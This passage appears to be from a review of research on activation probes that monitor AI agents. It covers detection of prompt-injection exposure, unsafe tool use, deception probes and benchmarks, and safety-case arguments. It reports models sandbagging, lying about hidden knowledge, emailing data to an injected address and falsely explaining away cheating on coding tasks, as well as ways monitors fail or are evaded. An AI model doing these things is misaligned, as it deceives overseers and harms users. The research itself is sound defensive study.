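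A poor contrast can mislead researchers even about whether an agent has been exposed to malicious content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. Their probe separated clean pages from pages with a malicious banner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But its AUROC for the malicious banner was 0.489 against scrambled text of the same length, position and colour, 0.718 against a harmless instruction, and 0.990 against a blank rectangle. The probe had apparently learned mainly to detect text on a banner. With only 20 test runs, the figure for scrambled text could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe may still be somewhat sensitive to meaning.

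Leaving attacks out of the training data prevents a probe from learning to detect exposure to an attack, but the probe can still fail under attack. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them under three kinds of attack. In most conditions, AUROC stayed near its already modest level on ordinary runs, but under an attack called system override on Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 0.695 to 0.431, worse than guessing. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty over the words of the tool call reached 0.758 there, and it beat the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition. However, that measure is available only after the model has written the call, while the probe reads the activation beforehand. A wrong call isn't necessarily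 dangerous, so these results concern reliability more than safety.

### Recognising an attack and obeying it

An agent can detect an attack and still fail to defend against it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns from difficult tasks with Qwen3-8B in which their probe had correctly detected an injection. A judge model read the agent's reasoning and its next action. In 31% of the turns, the agent did not mention the risk in its reasoning. In 47%, it recognised the risk but did not respond effectively. In only 22% did it make a clear defensive judgment and act safely.

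Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. For the same workplace scenario, they asked the model either to judge a proposed action as ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose its next action. A probe trained on activations from the judgment task also predicted whether the action was permitted in the choice task, with a best AUROC of 0.756 to 0.875, so that information was still present when the model chose.

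In steering experiments, however, Chen and colleagues found directions that pushed the judgment strongly toward BLOCK but had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the model's preference for the unsafe action as directions built from the choice task. The effect on the choice remained negligible when the model had to write BLOCK before choosing in the same conversation. This agrees with the earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, and gives a reason to doubt that measuring what a model recognises will predict what it does. But the experiment scored preferences among fixed options, and even the more effective directions moved those preferences only slightly, so it does not show how often steering would change an action.

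An exposure reading can still be useful if it triggers a minor precaution. When their probe's score passed a threshold, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage into the model's reasoning, saying that the model had just read untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On difficult settings, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% when the passage appeared at every turn. Here a false alarm adds a few sentences of reasoning but does not stop the task.

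Some failures remained. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris. With the inserted warning in its reasoning, the agent picked a suitable restaurant but then emailed the details to the address in the injected instruction.

### The risk of a whole trajectory

An action can also be unsafe without any attack. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises an agent only to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are correct, and no single message looks harmful. Jiao and Anderson call this *unsafe tool use* and contrast it with *harmful content*, which is visible in the words. They looked for both in finished *trajectories*, the full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

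A set of 180 pairs of trajectories isolated unsafe tool use. The two trajectories in each pair were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe description names and explains the tool's two inputs, while the unsafe one calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither. Another 258 pairs covered harmful content. Both agents in each of these pairs had the same scenario and tools, but only one produced something harmful.

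They then measured how often the unsafe member of a pair received the higher score, where 0.5 is chance. The outputs of three guard models, a type of text monitor, scored above 0.7 on harmful content but no better than chance on tool use. Yet a direction computed from the guards' activations ordered up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the result in Qwen3-4B fell from 0.981 to 0.544. The direction therefore responded to the tool in use, not to damaged descriptions in general.

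The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly orthogonal through most layers. Instability in the estimated directions doesn't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same set of pairs had a cosine similarity of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. Each direction also ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than its own, so a developer can't assume that a probe for harmful text will detect unsafe actions.

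However, the tool-use pairs all involve missing documentation, and nobody reran the agents to see whether the missing documentation led to mistakes. The direction derived from these pairs may be quite different from one for unauthorised payments. The two sets of pairs also came from different benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson ran a control within a single benchmark, where readouts for one risk scored only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. But they had first removed the direction common to both risks, which tends to leave remainders pointing in opposite directions and so partly explains the scores below 0.5.

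Their monitor, TACIT, applies a classifier to the activations of a small model as it reads a trajectory. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, safe and unsafe, and averages the two results. With a linear probe on Qwen3-4B, TACIT averaged 80.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. On benchmarks left out of training, the linear probe scored 62.6 and a more elaborate classifier scored 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best guard model. Much of the original advantage therefore came from training on similar data. Fully fine-tuning the same model on that data beat the linear probe by 3.5 points but did not beat the more elaborate classifier.

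TACIT runs a separate model over the agent's transcript after the run has ended and reads that model's activations, not the agent's. Its results support reading activations as an efficient way to classify trajectories, but they are not evidence that an agent's own activations can predict its next actions.

### The value of the agent's own activations

Activations from the model that acted could contain information that its text does not. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which activation-based predictors gave no consistent gain over text alone. They designed a more controlled test of whether monitors benefit from the original model's computations.

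In Oldfield and colleagues' agent task, a model decides whether to accept a proposed code change. The tool result includes a planted note that a human reviewer has already approved the change and that the model should accept it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model accepted, and trained monitors to predict whether it would have rejected the change without the note. Every case contained the note, so detecting it could not help the monitors make this prediction.

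Each monitor was a small set of added weights that the model used only after giving its answer. With these weights, the model answered a question about the stored computations from the run. One monitor used the original computations. The others used the same model's computations on a transcript that the researchers had reworded, packed into a single message, or preceded with an extra system prompt. All the monitors had to predict the behaviour in the original run.

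| AUROC on the agent task | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Extra system prompt | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Single message | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Reworded | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Model's preference for its answer | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The original computations did only about 0.01 better than the best altered version. On a separate task, which tested whether four models had changed a moral judgment to agree with a user's hint, the gain was between 0.004 and 0.014. The last row of the table uses no trained monitor, only the difference between the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers. In Gemma, this measure did slightly better than every monitor, but the data were scarce and the advantage could be due to chance.

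In the moral-judgment task, the original computations often helped more when rewording the question changed the answer the model would have given without the hint. In those cases the meaning of the text does not determine the answer, so details of the particular run presumably matter more. The original computations also helped monitors predict how Qwen3-14B would respond to a hint before it saw the hint, so they are useful for more than explaining a decision afterwards. All these decisions were one-word answers without written reasoning, which are much simpler than a long agent run.

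The altered transcripts still went through the same model, so this experiment does not measure what is lost by reading another model's activations. The loss seems to depend on what the monitor is meant to detect. Guan and colleagues' probes for harmful replies lost accuracy on text from a different model. Dong and colleagues found that a Qwen3-8B probe detected exposure to injections in other agents' runs about as well as those agents' own probes did. An operator whose agent runs on a closed model could therefore use a small open model to watch for injections, but this has been shown only for detecting exposure, not for predicting whether the agent will obey.

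## Probes for deception

Internal measures would be most useful for detecting deception, because a lie may leave no trace in the text. A careful reader could find a harmful request or an injected instruction there, but the reply "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not the model knows it. A monitor that reads only the conversation therefore has little evidence to distinguish the two cases. But it is very hard to tell whether an internal measure of deception works, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly.

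*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. Most benchmarks use the broader category of lying, which means stating something the model believes to be false. Neither definition covers honest mistakes.

### The labelling problem

To train a probe, researchers need to know which examples are deceptive. Chat models seldom lie on their own in ways that are easy to label, so researchers usually instruct them to lie or assign them a role that calls for it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that many of the resulting examples may not contain strategic deception.

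Some apparent examples of deception may be reflexes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned to respond to the name without considering what Alice will believe. Other examples look more like fiction. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to assure the president that no breach had occurred. It lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, so it may have been portraying a character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

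Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen counts as a lie under the usual rule, because Gemini names its real maker in other contexts, but it may have sincerely accepted what it was told.

One way to label examples of deception is to use the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states a plan to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable for current models. But if every deceptive example contains such a plan, a probe could succeed by detecting talk of deception, and researchers would not know whether it also detects lies that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

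Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out a circularity in testing lie detectors. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

### Apollo Research's linear probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The training examples are simple factual statements, some true and some false. Each appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear classifier is trained to predict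 from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. Training excludes the last five tokens of each statement, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make it true or false.

The probe generalised well from these artificial examples. It reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included a trading agent concealing its use of an inside tip and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*). The Apollo researchers reported recall of at least 96% with the threshold set for 1% false positives. They also warned that the probe wasn't robust enough to be the only defence, and it sometimes fired on honest replies.

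Cooney and colleagues later found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of averaging them within each reply. With this corrected, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error didn't affect the AUROC, but the probe would have missed considerably more deceptive replies than reported.

### Liars' Bench

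*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In some datasets, the model follows an instruction to lie. In others, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it, or a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

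*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.12, so the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in a Mistral model, where six kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at the deeper of the two layers tested. They conclude that the model represents this kind of lie as the reverse of an ordinary fabrication.

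There is a simpler explanation. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a score based only on whether the reply denies knowledge would reach an AUROC of 0.916. A score that treated every denial as honest would therefore get

1 − 0.916 = 0.084

A probe could score 0.12 just by classifying "I do not know" as honest, regardless of what the model knows. High scores are suspect for the same reason. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of this dataset, and it scored 0.95 on the other half, but wording alone could account for most of that score.

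Some of the labels are doubtful too. In a related dataset, a model under pressure not to help with a weapon picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's replies, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Where the key is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be correct.

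### One probe or several

To measure how much a probe's performance depends on its design, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

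The Gemma experiment compared only three layers, so its low figure for layers doesn't justify choosing one casually. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe to train probes at two layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the layer 40 probe detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

Because the instructions mattered so much, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

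The larger gain is an upper bound, because choosing the best probe for a dataset required its labels. Taking the highest of 16 noisy results also inflates the gain somewhat. When the researchers chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. When they generated new examples of each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight, so knowing the type helps but isn't a reliable way to choose a probe.

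They conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give some reason to keep looking for a general probe. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth or lie often failed on another, but a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. A general direction therefore exists for the lies they collected, but finding it required examples of every kind, and the researchers warn that the probe may still miss new kinds. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and never got their best result from it, but their training lies came from a different source than their test lies.

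### Attempts to improve transfer

One approach keeps the same training data but restricts what the probe can learn from it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They broke the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They had a language model read the examples at both extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply outside role-play. They trained a new probe on the 19 highest-rated components.

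AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. A search that used test labels to choose components reached 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. The activations therefore contain directions that transfer much better than the ones an ordinary probe finds, but the language model mostly failed to identify them for sandbagging. The ordinary probe already did well on another insider-trading test, so there was little room for improvement. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

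Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, adapted the method behind the Assistant Axis. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They then trained probes on each new reply's position along the three main directions of variation among these personas. They did the same for sycophancy and tested on ten datasets, five for each behaviour. Most of these probes did better than ordinary probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on, especially where ordinary probes had done badly, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

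The gain didn't carry over to a much larger model. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that a three-number probe of this kind averaged 0.639 on datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.732 for a probe on the full activations. They had more success subtracting the average honest persona from the average deceptive one and using the difference directly, with no training on lies. After they added four roles that deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts, the resulting persona direction averaged 0.916.

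The new roles may not be what helped, because adding random roles improved a persona direction by as much in about one in six trials. With the hazardous-knowledge dataset excluded, a direction from sycophantic to blunt personas did slightly better than the deception direction (0.936 against 0.917), even though none of those personas were designed as liars. Both directions may be detecting an evasive or ingratiating manner that often accompanies lies.

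To detect lies about knowledge, the researchers built a second direction based on whether the model knows the answer to a question. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details of real places, and inserted the same denial as the reply to each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a *knowledge direction*, which can't come from the wording of the replies because they are identical. The researchers then tested both directions on lies and honest replies with the same or nearly the same wording. The lower three rows of the table give AUROC on this test, and the last row gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

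| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction's gain over an ordinary probe on new datasets | +0.184 | +0.094 | −0.106 | +0.175 |
| Same wording: best persona direction | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Same wording: knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Same wording: random directions, upper limit | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

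An AUROC of 0.721 here is no better than a random direction can achieve by chance, even though it is well above the usual baseline of 0.5. The lies and honest denials are answers to different questions, so a direction that responds to a question's subject can separate them slightly. The knowledge direction did better than chance in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly so in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

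On Llama, a detector that added the persona and knowledge scores ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, it caught only 38% of the lies, compared with 47% for the persona direction alone. On eight datasets from an outside lie-detection competition, its AUROC averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784.

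### What a high score detects

A probe that fires on a lie may be responding to an intent to deceive, an instruction to be dishonest, a fictional role, a false statement, or the subject and wording of the conversation. Telling these apart requires examples where they occur separately. Monitors for agents similarly require cases where the agent is attacked and only its behavior varies.

Apollo's method trains probes on identical replies paired with different instructions, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction rather than deception. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the large effect of the instruction pair as evidence that probes detect intent, but it is equally consistent with probes recognising the instruction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of this kind. The best scored 0.992 on a test where, as in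 training, only the system prompt differed between honest and deceptive cases, but none scored above 0.706 on role-play, where the replies themselves differed. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play data with a larger model, so poor performance on role-play isn't inevitable. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer from lies about geography to lies about science and history, but all the lies used the same prompt template, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

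*Position* (2026) collected false or deceptive-sounding statements that a model made without any intent to deceive. The model was sarcastic, answered as a medieval peasant, or translated someone else's deceptive line. Deception probes often flagged these statements anyway, which is strong evidence against reading a high score as intent to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues likewise found that the standard probe flags harmless fiction.

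Falsehood doesn't fully explain what the standard probe flags either. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, instructed to protect the company, truthfully answered a question about what the company knew of software faults before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe built for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for.

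Ying and colleagues separated literal falsehood from broken expectations more systematically. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then labelled its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Under these labels, a probe that detected only falsehood would score near 0, and one that detected broken expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which fits neither. The labels are debatable, since few people would call a true statement a lie just because the speaker had been told to say something false. But the result shows that probes can stop distinguishing true statements from false ones when the context changes.

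Probes trained on ordinary truths were also poor at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. For Llama 70B, AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. The model may still handle sycophantic and other lies in overlapping ways. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that, in twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention components most important for sycophancy were also among the most important for lying. It attributes the poor transfer to probes fitting too closely to the task they were trained on.

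The test with identical denials controls for wording but not for the question. *Telling FIBS* (2026) controls for both. It keeps only questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then adds a hint toward another answer. Sampling the same prompt up to 16 times yields both replies that stick to the original answer and replies that follow the hint. Because both kinds of reply come from the same prompt, a probe can't use the question or the instruction to tell them apart. The paper's conclusions about detecting deception that a model doesn't put into words are more optimistic than most. However, a hint might persuade the model, in which case following it would be honest.

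Al Zami and colleagues tested steering on Llama in 27 scenarios, each with an unfavourable fact to hide. Steering toward the deceptive personas reduced disclosure of the fact from 48% to 20%, while steering along an ordinary probe's direction had no clear effect. The persona direction can therefore influence concealment, although the steered replies also took on the personas' manner of speaking.

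### Lies that come from training

Developers worry most about models that learn to deceive during training and do so without being told to in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models of this kind from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, and its reasoning referred to her gender, but it denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

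They compared three detectors on these lies and on lies the model was prompted to tell. Apollo's probe uses activations from the reply. Their own probe, Did-You-Lie, uses the activation at the point where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, without any activations. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

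| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked trained lies moderately well, but its threshold, set on ordinary replies, made it almost useless as an alarm. A further test, in which the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, helps explain why the two probes failed. Apollo's probe did no better than guessing on these lies either, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie however it arises. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it.

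A judge model that read the test models' reasoning was the best detector of trained lies, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. On prompted lies, tested across 31 models, every detector's accuracy rose with the capability of the model being tested. Nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained lies.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a harmful model that doesn't lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) studied a version of Mistral 7B that treated its harmful conduct as justified. In the layers used to detect deceptive intent, the probe flagged this model only 21% of the time, close to its rate for an honest model. The model may well not have been lying, in which case the probe's result was correct.

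## From an internal reading to a safety claim

As with a lie detector, there is a gap between what other internal measures detect and what a developer would like to claim based on them.

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail close such gaps with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies a similar approach to the monitors that watch AI agents inside a company. It splits the developer's assurance into separate claims, which independent evaluators would test on site. Three of the claims are that monitors cover every internal use of the model, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors are trustworthy. A developer can meet one claim and fail another, since even an excellent probe gives no protection in a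 system where it isn't running.

### The argument and its premises

For an internal measure, the argument runs from "the reading is safe" to "the model is safe", and it needs five premises:

1. The measure captures the property that its name suggests.
2. It tracks the model's behaviour in the conditions of actual use.
3. It keeps its meaning when the model changes.
4. It still works when someone optimises against it.
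5. Its error rates are low enough for the decision at hand.

A measure can score well without capturing the intended property. For example, Sinha's first probe for unsafe actions mostly detected exposure to an attack.

Accuracy on a test set also doesn't show that a measure works on the cases where it could prevent harm. Karne's internal monitors caught far more of the indirectly worded requests that the model refused than of those it answered, and a claim that the monitors prevent harm has to rest on the answered ones.

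Even measures designed to track changes in a model can fail when the model changes. For example, the trait-space monitor raised no alarm when fine-tuning began from an already misaligned model.

Internal measures can also fail when a model is optimised against them. Attackers can similarly search for inputs that evade the measure, without changing the model. Kramár and colleagues concede that their probes do little to stop attackers who adapt.

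The last premise depends on what the developer does with the reading. The trait-space monitor's error rates, for example, suit a trigger for behavioural tests better than an automatic stop to training. For a release decision, the important number is the share of *safe* readings that come from unsafe models. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models are unsafe, and that the measure gives a safe reading to 95% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 855 safe models and 30 unsafe ones pass, and the share of unsafe models among those that pass is

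30 / (855 + 30) ≈ 3.4%

The measure has cut the risk from 10% to 3.4%. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much damage an unsafe model could do, which can't be determined from the measure.

A narrower safety claim is much easier to support. For example, a developer could claim, "At this threshold, the probe sends at least 90% of these attacks on this version of the model to a reviewer." This requires no assumptions about future versions or unknown attacks, and an outside evaluator with enough labelled attacks could check it in an afternoon.

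### Moving a measure to another model

The premise about changing models has received some mathematical attention. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, begin with two models that give exactly the same output scores for every input. They prove that, under fairly standard conditions, the final-layer activations of the two models differ only by an invertible affine map:

h′ = Mh + b

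where h and h′ are the activations of the two models for the same input, M is an invertible matrix, and b is a constant shift. Every linear probe on one model therefore has an exact counterpart on the other. If the original probe has weights w, the counterpart has weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw and an adjusted threshold, and it gives every input the same verdict.

Cosine similarity has no such guarantee, because an affine map can change angles. For example, the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a second model doubles the second coordinate and halves its output layer's weight on that coordinate, the outputs are identical and the direction is still (1, 0), but the activation becomes (3, 8) and the cosine similarity falls to 3/√73, or about 0.35. Doubling the first coordinate instead would double the projection. The same threshold on either measure can therefore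 give different results for two models that behave identically.

The theorem covers only the final layer, but most safety measures read the middle layers, where Lee and Kondor say the relation between models may be looser or only approximate. Their experiments are a better guide to practice. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-7B, ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen-7B and a target model, and fitted a map between the two sets of activations. They kept only the part of the activation that the 11 probes read, and used no labels from the target. The table gives AUROC for five of the probes, with a randomly initialised network as a control.

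| Probe for | On Qwen-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe worked almost as well after it was transferred to the new model, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its value. A developer who checked the method on sentiment and then trusted it on jailbreaks would have made a bad mistake. Lee and Kondor also conclude that a transferred monitor needs validation on its new model before anyone relies on it.

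Lee and Kondor also propose a warning sign that needs no labels, which is the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the span of the existing ones. For privacy violations, the share was only 1.4%, and the restricted map gave an AUROC of 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 for a map of the full activation. They count cases like this as "silent failures" of the full map, and found them for 5 of 21 concepts. The term is somewhat misleading, because the monitors worked, but the developer had no advance indication that they would. A developer with labels to test the result would choose the full map. The warning sign is also rough. A probe for sexually explicit content, with a share of 2.0%, reached 0.777 on Mistral through the restricted map, while one for harmful content in general, with a share of 12.4%, reached 0.719.

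The same construction means that a set of low readings can rule out little. A linear probe measures an activation along one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its score. A Qwen-7B activation has 3,584 entries, so 11 probes leave at least 3,573 dimensions in which the activation could change without affecting any of the scores. Most of that variation is surely grammar and subject matter, but 11 safe readings are evidence about at most 11 properties, and a claim that the model is safe covers many more.

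Imperfect transfer can still be useful when some errors are acceptable. Lee and Kondor had each target model write eight replies to every prompt and used the transferred probes to pick the safest. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral, and the models refused 5% to 6% of harmless prompts. These improvements are quite good, but a rate of 58.4% clearly cannot support a claim that Mistral is safe.

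### When the reading and the output disagree

A conflict between an internal reading and a model's output does not by itself show that the reading is wrong. Researchers want internal measures for cases in which the text looks fine but something else is wrong, and in those cases a useful measure has to conflict with the text. A measure that always agreed with the output would add nothing except speed. But a useless measure can also conflict with the output, so researchers need further tests to determine whether the reading is right.

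Agreement needs explaining too. The table lists the main explanations for each combination of reading and output, and tests that would help separate them.

| Reading | Output | Competing explanations | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The model is safe in these conditions. The measure and the judge share an error. The model has a weakness that these conditions don't expose. | Label cases using information that neither the measure nor the judge had. Perturb the activations. Repeat the test in more realistic conditions. |
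| Safe | Unsafe | The direction captures another property. The harmful computation happens at a later layer or token. The judge has mistaken a harmless reply for a harmful one. | Compare cases that differ only in behaviour. Read other layers and tokens. Have a person read the reply. |
| Unsafe | Safe | A later layer overrides the signal. The model recognises harm but has no intent to cause it. The direction captures another property. The judge has missed real harm. | Remove the signal or block the later layers, with random changes as a control. Score harmless discussions of the same subject. Have a person read the reply. |
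| Unsafe | Unsafe | The measure reads a cause of the behaviour. The measure and the behaviour both depend on the subject or wording. The measure and the judge share an error and flag harmless text. | Steer along the direction, with random directions as a control. Compare harmful and harmless replies to the same prompt. Have a person read the reply. |

Reading the reply is the easiest test, so it should usually come first, but a quick reading can mislead. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on coding tasks. An automatic grader had marked some solutions as cheating, and on a first skim the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. A closer look showed that the explanations were false, because the numbers they gave differed from those in the code. If an internal measure had flagged these runs, someone who had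 only skimmed the explanations would probably have dismissed the flag as a false positive.

An unsafe internal reading is often harmless when the reply is safe, since it may show only that the model recognised a harmful request. The reading is more worrying if a small steering intervention turns the refusal into compliance, since that suggests that the safeguard acts late and might fail under pressure. However, steering shows only that a direction can change the behaviour, not whether it did so in the case at hand, which is usually the question.

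The opposite divergence, where the internal reading looks safe but the output is harmful, is easier to interpret because the harm is visible. When the AMS scanner passed an uncensored Llama model, it probably gave an accurate measure of how well the model recognises harm, and the only mistake was to treat that as a measure of safety.

Two safe results are the combination most likely to go unexamined, and the dissociated models produced exactly that in ordinary tests.

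Lee and Kondor also looked for two kinds of mismatch between request and response, risky requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score can't pick out both. If it rises with risk and falls with refusal, it is highest for answered risky requests but lowest for refused harmless ones. Multiplying the scores solves this because, with each coded as +1 or −1, the product is −1 for both kinds of mismatch and +1 otherwise. A probe of this form reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear one. The linear probe presumably did so well because one kind of mismatch was more common than the other. An operator would still want to separate the two kinds afterwards, since harmful compliance is more serious than over-refusal, which is mostly an annoyance.

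### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to include internal evidence in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 presents such evidence in a section on how reliable its alignment assessment is. It is included because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions from behavioural tests.

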